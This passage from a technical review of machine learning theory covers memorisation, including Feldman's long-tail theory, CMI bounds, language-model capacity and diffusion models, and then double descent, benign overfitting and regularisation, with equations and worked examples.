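$$\text{error}(\mathcal A)\;\ge\;\text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb E[\text{number of single examples that }\mathcal A\text{ gets wrong}],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

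The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in $n$ examples. In the example above, it is $\frac{370}{1{,}370}\cdot\frac1n\approx 0.27/n$. Feldman also calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

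The theory also implies that memorisation should not matter if no subpopulation has a frequency near $1/n$, because ignoring single examples then adds negligible error, however many there are. It also should not matter if the learner can infer a label from the rest of the data, because it can then fit the example without memorising it.

The basic theorem treats each subpopulation as a single point. To extend it to real images, Feldman assumes that a learner usually makes the same prediction for members of the same subpopulation. He proves this for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions, but only argues that it is likely for deep networks.

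Arpit and colleagues concluded from experiments with dropout and similar methods that memorisation is unnecessary. Feldman replies that nearly all of their regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly but reached at most 78% test accuracy. By his definition, these networks were still memorising a great deal.

Better evidence comes from differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any single example can change the trained model. A strict limit prevents the model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a comparison in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. But private training adds noise, which may also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

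### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory more directly. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example was left out of about 30% of the runs, so they could estimate all the memorisation values for a dataset from the same set of networks. Retraining a network without each of 50,000 examples in turn would have taken millions of runs.

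On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation value of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised examples therefore improved accuracy more than randomly chosen ones did, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images.

The theory also predicts that a memorised example should help with a few similar test images and hardly any others. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which the network had memorised the training image and its presence raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, and 774 of these images depended on just one training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, the results were as follows:

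| CIFAR-100 test images | Trained on all images | Trained without the paired images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The drop on the 888 images accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. This is close to what the theory predicts, though the result could easily have been different. On MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, the same search found only 35 pairs.

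Some of the effect comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 contains many of these. An image that helps only with its own near-duplicate is weak evidence about performance on new photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in different photographs. Feldman and Zhang infer that limiting memorisation will hurt accuracy most on under-represented groups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

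### Examples that are better left unfitted

Not every label is worth fitting, however. Suppose a training set has 100 similar photographs of sparrows, one of them labelled "frog". A model can learn the correct label from the other 99, so fitting the wrong one gains nothing and, as Feldman accepts, can worsen predictions for similar sparrows. For an isolated example with a doubtful label, he multiplies the extra error from not fitting it by the margin by which the given label is more probable than any other. This extra error therefore disappears as the labels become unreliable.

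Arpit and colleagues saw held-out accuracy fall while their networks fitted random labels, which shows directly that memorising wrong labels can do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, likewise warns that memorising errors may degrade a model when the noise rate is high. Common image benchmarks have few wrong labels, mostly on unusual images, which would explain why fitting every training example works well on these benchmarks.

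A developer cannot use memorisation values to decide which training examples are useful enough to keep. The review *SoK* (2023) points out that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones both strongly influence the model's predictions for them. Only the useful ones also improve the prediction for some test example, and the developer can't identify those from the training set alone.

### Convex problems in which accuracy requires memorisation

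Feldman's theorem depends on an assumption about the data. In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) found problems in which memorisation is unavoidable for a different reason. In stochastic convex optimisation, a learner sees $n$ independent samples from an unknown distribution $\mathcal D$ and chooses $d$ parameters $\theta$ to make the expected loss $F_{\mathcal D}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D}[f(\theta,z)]$ small. The loss $f$ is convex in $\theta$, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

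These problems need not have labels, so Attias and colleagues measure memorisation by how much the trained parameters reveal about which examples were in the training set. They draw $n$ pairs of examples and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which one goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the number of bits that someone who can see all the pairs learns about the coin tosses from the trained parameters. It lies between 0 and $n$.

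Their theorem is that there is a convex loss, which changes no faster than the parameters do, with the following property. Take any algorithm that comes within a small $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss on every distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for some $\delta\le\varepsilon$. If $n$ is large enough for the algorithm to achieve this, and $d$ is at least of order $n^2\log n$, then for some distribution

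$$\mathrm{CMI}_{\mathcal D}(\mathcal A_n)=\Omega\!\left(\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". The best algorithms need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so an algorithm that uses its data efficiently reveals information about a constant fraction of them. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate, both quantities are of order $1/\varepsilon$. Attias and colleagues also construct an adversary who knows $\mathcal D$ and can identify a constant fraction of the training examples while rarely accusing a new one.

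In their basic hard problem, every example $z$ is a list of $d$ coordinates equal to $\pm1/\sqrt d$, and the loss is $-\langle\theta,z\rangle$, so the learner has to choose a $\theta$ that points in the direction of the mean. A simple learner averages its training examples. Suppose $n=100$, $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and each sign is equally likely. The inner product of the average with a training example contains that example's own contribution, $1/n=0.01$, and a random part with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{nd}=0.0001$. For a new example only the random part remains, so an observer can easily identify every training example. The weights of Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier likewise contained the noise of each training point. The theorem shows that, for this loss, any learner that is accurate on every distribution must leave such traces.

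The result also undermines bounds that limit the generalisation gap to about $\sqrt{\mathrm{CMI}/n}$. When CMI is a constant fraction of $n$, the bound stays constant as $n$ grows, however accurate the learner is.

Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) clarified how far the theorem extends in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization*. In several versions of the problem, they found a sharp threshold close to the lowest error that differentially private algorithms can reach. Every data-efficient algorithm with noticeably lower error must memorise a constant fraction of its examples, while some algorithms with error at or above the threshold memorise none. They also show that this dichotomy fails in ordinary classification. For a class with VC dimension $v$, an observer can identify only on the order of $v\log^2 n$ of the $n$ training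 examples, which is a small share when $n$ is large.

*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows that projecting and compressing the parameters can turn any algorithm that memorises into one that doesn't, with comparable generalisation error. This need not conflict with the result of Attias and colleagues, because they require a loss close to the best possible, whereas generalisation error in this literature usually means the gap in loss between training and new data.

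The theorem is hard to apply in practice because of the dimension it requires. For 50,000 examples, $n^2\log n$ is about 27 billion. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proves a related result for a family of linear predictors, including regularised logistic regression, that needs a dimension only proportional to $n$. At the optimal sample size, even an observer who sees only the difference between the model's losses on the two examples in each pair can learn on the order of $n$ bits about which examples were used for training. This result is also a worst case over distributions. Yueksel notes that a learner that always returns the correct answer for one distribution ignores its data and reveals nothing about them.

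### Counting the bits in a language model

These theorems give lower limits on memorisation but don't measure how much a trained network can hold. Morris and colleagues measured this by training small language models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens (the units a language model reads), drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries $\log_2 2048=11$ bits and a string carries 704. Seeing one string doesn't help to predict another, so any improvement over guessing must come from memorisation.

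If a model gives a string $x$ the probability $p(x)$, we can use the model to encode $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. If training shortens the code for a string from 704 bits to 100, the model has stored 604 bits about it. Morris and colleagues added up these reductions over the whole training set and repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took the level it reached as the model's capacity.

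They did this for GPT-2-style models, mostly with between 80,000 and 7 million parameters. One with 667,000 parameters stored about 2.6 million bits, enough for about 3,700 complete strings. Across sizes, the estimate was about 3.6 bits per parameter, with most individual models between 3 and 4. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

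Ordinary text needs another step, because a model can compress a sentence it has never seen by knowing the language. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$ that stands for general knowledge of the data. Unintended memorisation is what $\hat\theta$ adds to it:

$$\text{mem}_U(x)\approx -\log_2 p(x\mid\theta)+\log_2\max\{p(x\mid\hat\theta),\,p(x\mid\theta)\}.$$

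If a sentence takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 120 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 80 bits of it. If the reference model needs no more bits than the trained one, the amount memorised is zero. Any other information the trained model holds about the text counts as generalisation. The result depends on the reference model, since a weak one would make common knowledge look like memorisation. For text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on much more data, including the one that compressed the evaluation text best.

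They then trained models on 64-token passages from the web, with duplicates removed. Unintended memorisation grew with the amount of text until the models were full, then fell with still more text as the models replaced details of individual passages with patterns that many passages share. The passages that models memorised most contained rare tokens. In one model trained mainly on English, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages included text in other languages, and the model could reproduce one whole Japanese passage from a single token.

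Test loss followed a double descent as the dataset grew, rising as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity and falling quickly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can no longer store examples separately has to save space by sharing information between them, and that this produces generalisation. The timing of the fall is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment does not isolate the mechanism. Test loss also fell for random strings, which have no shared patterns, so in that case the model can only have become less confident in wrong predictions.

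Capacity also predicted how well membership inference worked. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to their small models and tested it on larger ones. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, it predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 at three dataset sizes, and they measured 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. The largest of these datasets had only about seven tokens per parameter. They note that current language models train on 100 or more tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the formula predicts that the attack does no better than chance on an average passage. On their largest datasets, models reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so generalisation explained every successful reconstruction. These results hold for text without duplicates, and as the Japanese passage shows, a low average can hide strong memorisation of a few examples.

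### Rare tasks and larger models

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied what a model with limited capacity leaves out, starting with a linear model trained on a mixture of regression tasks. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, and its $j$-th feature accounts for an amount $\lambda_{k,j}$ of what there is to predict. They proved that the best model with room for $N$ features keeps those with the largest utility, $u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$.

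Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each strength by the task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04 for the common task's first five features, and 0.05 for the rare task's first. A model with four features uses them all for the common task. A model with five also learns the rare task's first feature, because its utility is higher than that of the common task's fifth. More data of the same kind would not change this order, so the four-feature model never learns the rare task, although it could if trained on that task alone.

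Width also affects how well a model retains what it learns from rare examples during training. As the model learns the common tasks, the updates they produce shrink. In a wide model, they become weak enough that what the model has learned from a rare example survives until the next one arrives. A narrow model still makes errors on the common tasks, and the updates that reduce those errors overwrite what it learned from the rare example. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for long periods, in one case 1,280 steps, and then supplied it in larger doses to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow models lost most of what they had gained between doses, while wide models kept it and built on it.

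They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks, comparing two tokens according to a hidden order and performing modular addition on two tokens. Instances of the tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and also answered held-out instances correctly, so they had not only memorised answers. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, with a cosine similarity of $0.10\pm0.09$. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the overlap was close to zero.

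In Feldman's theory, a stored label helps with a few similar cases, whereas here the model retains traces of several examples for long enough to find the rule behind them. Huang and colleagues see this as support for Feldman, but they measured retention and interference, not his leave-one-out values. They also call their account one of several complementary explanations for the advantage of large models, and note that making a task more frequent in the data may take fewer resources than enlarging the model.

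### Image generators that do not copy their data

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, raise the opposite puzzle, because in theory they should memorise everything. During training, a network receives a training image with added Gaussian noise and has to predict the clean image. For a noisy image $z$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is a weighted average of the training images $x_i$:

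$$\hat x(z)=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 100 and 110 from $z$. With $\sigma^2=25$, they receive weights of 55% and 45%, and the prediction is a blur of both. With $\sigma^2=1$, the closer image receives 99.3% of the weight. Generation starts from pure noise and lowers $\sigma$ towards zero, so a network at the exact optimum would almost always produce a training image. Real diffusion models mostly produce new images, so they must depart from the optimum in some useful way.

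Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, attribute this to two properties of convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends mainly on a patch of the input around it (locality), and the network applies the same rule at every position (equivariance). They calculated the best denoiser that satisfies both constraints. It applies the same kind of weighted average to each patch separately, so different parts of the picture can follow different training images. If four regions could each follow any of 1,000 images independently, there would be $10^{12}$ combinations. The actual number is smaller because neighbouring patches must match where they overlap.

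Their formula needs only the training images and a patch size fitted for each noise level, not a trained network. Starting from the same noise, it predicted the individual images that trained convolutional networks produced, with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96 on four datasets, where 1 is a perfect match. Predicting individual images is a demanding test, since the theory could have been wrong about every one. The formula was less accurate for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. The median for those networks was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10.

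Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, looked instead at how long training takes to approach the optimum. They trained standard image networks on sets of small greyscale face photographs. The networks began to generate good images after a time $\tau_{\text{gen}}$ that did not depend on the number of training images $n$. They began to copy training images only after a later time $\tau_{\text{mem}}$, which grew in proportion to $n$, so ten times as many photographs allowed about ten times as much training before copying started. Beyond a certain $n$, which depended on the size of the network, the networks never started copying. Bonnaire and colleagues also derived both timescales mathematically for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns.

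Locality explains what kind of new image a network produces. A network that is able to memorise usually hasn't done so by the time training stops, because copying sets in slowly. In the face experiments, locality can't be the only reason the networks produced new images instead of copies, because the same networks copied their data when the training set was small and training went on long enough.

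## Why can test error fall again once a model is large enough to fit everything?

The ninth-order polynomial, which had exactly as many coefficients as data points, predicted badly, and the bias-variance trade-off implies that a larger model should do even worse. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, enlarged models past this point and found that test error fell again, typically to below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent.

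One of their demonstrations also uses ten data points. The model is a weighted sum of units $\max(v_1x+v_2,0)$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are random and fixed, so training sets only the weights. The curve passes through all ten points with either 40 or 4,000 units, but it is smoother with 4,000, and the overall size of the weights, on a common scale, drops from about 695 to 159.

Belkin and colleagues' main experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits and random Fourier features, which are waves with random directions and frequencies computed from the pixels. When many settings of the weights fitted the data exactly, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest sum of squares. As the number of features grew, test error first followed the usual U-shaped curve, falling and then rising. It peaked at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Beyond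 the threshold, the error fell below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. The size of the weights also peaked at the threshold and then shrank.

They found a similar curve for networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits. The curve peaked at about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden units), or one parameter for each of the ten outputs on each image. Because small networks are hard to train, each network below the threshold started with the weights of the next smaller one, while those above it started with random weights. This change of procedure might itself have affected the shape of the curve, but double descent was still clearly visible when every network started with random weights, although the results were more scattered.

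### Training time and dataset size

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in deep networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and trained each version on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They also added label noise by replacing a fixed share of the labels, often 10 to 20%, with random wrong ones. With 15% label noise, test error peaked near the width at which the network could just fit the training set. Five-layer convolutional networks and transformers trained to translate between languages gave the same result.

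Label noise made the peak higher but was not always necessary. Without label noise, ResNets on CIFAR-100 and the translation models still had a peak, but the curve for ResNets on CIFAR-10 only flattened near the threshold.

A network's ability to fit its data also depends on how long training lasts, so Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity (EMC). For a training procedure $\mathcal T$ and a source of data $\mathcal D$, it is the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly:

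$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\mathcal D,\varepsilon}(\mathcal T)=\max\big\{n:\ \mathbb E_{S\sim\mathcal D^n}[\text{training error of }\mathcal T(S)]\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

Suppose a network can fit 20,000 images after 100 epochs and 60,000 after 1,000 epochs. On a training set of 50,000 images, it crosses the interpolation threshold between those two times. Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that raising effective model complexity (EMC), the number of examples a network can fit, lowers test error when EMC is well below or well above the training set size $n$, and that it may lower or raise test error when the two are close.

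If so, a double descent should also appear during the training of a single network, and with label noise it did. The test error of large networks fell, rose as they began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again. For medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. For small networks, it only fell. None of the settings tested without label noise showed a double descent over training time.

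The conjecture also implies that more data can increase test error, because a larger dataset moves the threshold towards larger models and can put a given model at the peak. Increasing the number of training sentences from 4,000 to 18,000 raised the test loss of some translation models. For convolutional networks near the threshold on CIFAR-10, using four times as much data did not improve performance.

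The position of the peak is the best test of the conjecture. Label noise, data augmentation and additional examples all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. A measure such as VC dimension could not have predicted the shift due to label noise, because it does not depend on the labels. Whether a peak appears at all is a weaker test. Nakkiran and colleagues chose $\varepsilon=0.1$ by rule of thumb and had no formula for how close to $n$ counts as close, so the absence of a peak near the threshold would not refute the conjecture.

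### The peak in linear regression

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the threshold effectively only one model fits the data, and fitting even slightly noisy labels greatly increases its test error. Far above the threshold, many models fit, and training can find one that fits the noise with little increase in test error. In linear regression, this effect can be calculated exactly, and the calculation here follows *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019).

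Each of $n$ examples has a vector $x$ of $p$ independent features with variance 1, and a label $y=x\cdot\beta+\text{noise}$. Let $g=p/n$ be the ratio of parameters to examples, $s$ the noise variance, and $r=\|\beta\|^2$ the strength of the signal. The excess risk is the expected squared difference between a model's prediction for a new input $x$ and the true value $x\cdot\beta$.

When $g<1$, one set of weights minimises the training error. The noise shifts these weights away from $\beta$, most of all in directions where the training inputs vary least. Let $d_i^2$ be the sum of the squared inputs along direction $i$. The weight's error in that direction has variance $s/d_i^2$. With $s=0.25$, a direction with $d_i^2=100$ has a typical error of 0.05, and one with $d_i^2=0.01$ has a typical error of 5. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the excess risk is $s\sum_i 1/d_i^2$. If there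 are far more examples than features, every $d_i^2$ is close to $n$ and the sum is about $p/n$. As $p$ approaches $n$, the inputs in a random training set barely vary in some directions, so their $d_i^2$ approaches zero and the sum grows without limit. For large $n$ and $p$, the sum equals $g/(1-g)$.

When $g>1$, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Take a single example with features $(1,1)$ and label 2. The weights $(2,0)$, $(5,-3)$ and $(1,1)$ all fit it, and $(1,1)$ has the smallest norm. Gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution with no explicit penalty on the norm. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit that is a combination of those inputs.

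This solution makes two kinds of error. It sets the weights to zero in every direction that the $n$ examples do not cover, so on average it misses a share $1-n/p$ of the signal. It also fits the noise, but there are now $n$ directions with $p$ features to spread over, so $n$ and $p$ swap places in the earlier calculation. Replacing $g$ with $1/g$ in $g/(1-g)$ gives $1/(g-1)$. In total,

$$\text{excess risk}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{s\,g}{1-g} & g<1,\\[2mm] r\Big(1-\dfrac1g\Big)+\dfrac{s}{g-1} & g>1.\end{cases}$$

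For $r=1$ and $s=0.25$ the values are:

| $g$ | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The second descent comes entirely from the noise. With more features, the model can fit the same noise with smaller weights. In the example with one data point, four features equal to 1 would allow four weights of 0.5, whose squares add up to 1 instead of 2.

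The formula also applies when the number of features is fixed and the dataset grows. With 1,000 features, the excess risk is 0.75 for 500 examples, 2.25 for 1,111 and 0.25 for 2,000, so more than doubling the data can triple the excess risk. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this case.

Under this formula, large models have no advantage. The lowest excess risk beyond the threshold is 0.75, at $g=2$, which is three times the value at $g=0.5$ and not much better than the excess risk of 1 from always predicting zero. As $g$ grows further, the excess risk rises back towards 1.

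### Results from 1989 and 1990

Belkin and colleagues thought that earlier researchers had probably overlooked double descent because their usual practices hid the peak in test error. Classical statistics mostly used small, fixed sets of features. Richer models nearly always came with regularisation, and engineers usually stopped training a network once its test error was no longer improving.

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that the peak was already in the literature. Vallet and colleagues saw it in 1989 in experiments with minimum-norm regression on artificial data. In 1990 the physicist Manfred Opper and his colleagues proved, for certain settings with infinitely many features, that predictions improve on both sides of the point where the number of examples equals the number of features. In 2000 the pattern-recognition researcher Robert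 Duin published curves for real data that look much like the 2018 curves.

For linear models, then, a theory of the peak came only a year after the first observation, and long before the peak puzzled anyone in deep networks. The theory had little effect on the general view, and Belkin and colleagues could still quote a textbook saying that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly. Their experiments turned a known result about one method into a question about learning in general, and many theorists then returned to linear regression to answer it.

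Loog and colleagues also point out that not every method has a peak. The linear support vector machine, which chooses the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points, improves steadily as the number of training examples per feature increases. Reaching the interpolation threshold is therefore not enough to cause a peak, which also depends on how a method chooses among its possible fits.

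### Data that favour large models

Two changes to the assumptions make large linear models better than small ones. In the calculation above, the model's features always contained the whole signal. In practice, a small model lacks some of the relevant information, and adding features supplies more of it. The part of the signal that the features miss acts like extra noise. Hastie and colleagues analyse the case where the missing share of the signal shrinks as a power of $1+g$. With $r=1$, $s=0.25$ and a missing share of $1/(1+g)$, no model below the threshold does better than predicting zero, and the best model has $g\approx 6$, with an excess risk of about 0.94. The optimum is now beyond the threshold, although the gain is small and the error still rises again for very large $g$. Because the missing signal acts as noise, the error has a peak even when $s=0$, which may be why Nakkiran and colleagues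 saw peaks on some datasets without adding label noise.

A stronger effect appears when all the features depend on a few hidden quantities. Suppose 20 such quantities determine the label, and each feature is a mixture of them plus some noise of its own. Each added feature is then another imperfect measurement of the same 20 quantities, and the errors average out. In this model the test error keeps falling as features are added beyond the threshold, and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. This happens because the true weights lie in the directions along which the inputs vary most. If the true weights were spread evenly over all directions, large models would do no better than in the simplest calculation.

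Fitting noise is thus a general cause of the peak, but how much a larger model helps depends on the structure of the data. These linear models also use fixed features, whereas a network learns its own, so the results apply most directly to very wide networks, which train almost like linear models.

Wilson applies his compression argument to the second descent. Larger networks beyond the threshold can be more compressible, so the PAC-Bayes bound can fall along with the test error. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) also studies double descent through compression.

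### Benign overfitting

Test error can fall a second time and still end high, as it did in the table. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed when minimum-norm regression can meet a stricter standard, fitting noisy labels exactly while still predicting almost as well as the best linear rule.

Fitting noisy training examples adds little to test error if it barely changes the model's predictions on new inputs. Suppose the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and very slightly in a huge number of others. Each training example has its own random pattern in the weak directions, and when there are enough of these directions, the patterns of different examples barely overlap. The model can then correct its prediction for one noisy example by adding a multiple of that example's pattern to the weights, which hardly changes its prediction for any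 other input. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier stored the noise of its training points in the same way.

To state the condition, let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after the first $k$ (here $r_k$ has nothing to do with the signal strength $r$):

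$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If all the remaining variances are equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. If a few of them dominate, both are small. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least some constant multiple of $n$. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds

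$$s\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the risk. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating $k^*$ strong directions from $n$ examples, and the second is the cost of hiding the noise in the rest. Overfitting is benign when both terms are small and $r_0/n$ is small too. The last requirement stops the weak directions from having so much variance in total that the model loses the signal.

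Take 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Then $r_0=20$, $k^*=10$ and $R_{10}=100{,}000$, so the noise adds on the order of $0.02\,s$. Overfitting can be harmful in several ways:

- With only 1,000 weak directions, each with variance 0.01, no effective rank is much larger than $n$, and the excess risk stays above a fixed fraction of $s$. There are 1,010 features for 1,000 examples, so this is the peak at the interpolation threshold again.
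- If each variance is half the one before, $r_k$ is 2 for every $k$. However many directions there are, too few of them matter to hide the noise.
- If all directions have equal variance, as in the table, a large $p$ hides the noise well but $r_0/n=g$ is large. At $g=10$ the noise cost only 0.03, while the model missed 90% of the signal.

Benign overfitting occurs only under narrow conditions when the number of directions is infinite and their variances are fixed. For variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, it requires $\alpha$ to be exactly 1 and $\beta$ to be greater than 1. It is much easier in a finite space with many more dimensions than examples. There, adding the same small amount of noise to every input coordinate is enough, provided that the total noise is small compared with $n$ but not exponentially small.

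Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks. Even in very wide networks that train like linear models, the features do not meet the theorem's assumption of independent components. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that when a method minimises a norm other than the usual sum of squares, whether overfitting is benign can differ sharply between Gaussian and other data. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies harmful overfitting in image generators.

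### Regularisation removes the peak

The calculation for linear regression also shows how to avoid the peak. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$ to the average squared error, which stops the model from using huge weights in directions that the training data barely cover. With the best penalty for each size, $\lambda = gs/r$, the five excess risks in the table become 0.18, 0.35, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.92, rising steadily with no peak at $g=1$. Hastie and colleagues show that cross-validation, which tests each candidate penalty on held-out examples, finds an equally good penalty in the limit of large datasets. When some of the relevant features are missing, the tuned model does best near $g=1$, where the unpenalised model does worst.

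OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, likewise says that the effect appears without early stopping or regularisation, which is a little too simple. Optimal early stopping removed double descent in most of their settings, but a peak remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100. Their convolutional networks also still showed double descent with some weight decay and 20% label noise.

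The peak therefore comes largely from fitting noisy data without regularisation, but the advantage of large models need not have the same cause. In the model with a few hidden quantities, the best ridge penalty for a very large model is zero, so minimum-norm interpolation does as well as any ridge regression.

### One curve or two?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the results that Belkin and colleagues had reported for methods other than neural networks. They objected that the plots combined different ways of adding parameters on one horizontal axis. For decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first added parameters by giving each tree more leaves. Once a single tree could fit all the data, it had no more leaves to add, so they averaged over more and more trees instead. Test error followed an ordinary U or L shape as leaves were added and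 fell steadily as trees were added. Double descent appeared only because the plot joined these two curves. When Curth and colleagues switched from leaves to trees at a different point, the peak moved there or vanished.

Curth and colleagues also found two ways to add parameters in linear regression, which seems to have only one. Up to $n$ features, each new feature adds a weight that the model fits to the labels. Beyond $n$, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a regression with exactly $n$ weights on $n$ combinations of the features, chosen without using the labels. Additional features improve these combinations without increasing their number. By fixing the number of combinations at other values, Curth and colleagues could again move the peak and also produce several peaks.

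They then measured complexity in a way that allows for this. All of these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x_0)=\sum_i w_i(x_0)\,y_i$. The effective number of parameters is $n$ times the average of $\sum_i w_i(x_0)^2$ over new inputs. If a method averages the labels of the $k$ nearest training points, each weight is $1/k$ and the effective number is $n/k$. In the worked example it equals $n$ at $g=0.5$, $10n$ at $g=1.1$, $n$ at $g=2$ and $n/9$ at $g=10$. The double descent curves for trees, boosting and regression folded back into U shapes when plotted against this number.

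This explains why counting parameters is misleading, and its claim that the peak can be moved away from the interpolation threshold could have turned out to be false. The restored U shape is weaker evidence because, for labels with constant noise, the effective number of parameters is proportional to the variance, so error plotted against it will almost inevitably rise at the high end. The practical result still stands, since adding raw parameters did improve predictions.

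Curth and colleagues give another reason why statisticians missed the second descent. Statisticians often judged a method by how well it predicted new noisy labels for the training inputs. A model that interpolates returns the old label at each of those inputs, so all such models score the same on this measure, whatever their size.

Their study leaves out deep networks on purpose. Whether a network's parameter count also combines two kinds of complexity is an open question.

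### From stored examples to stored features

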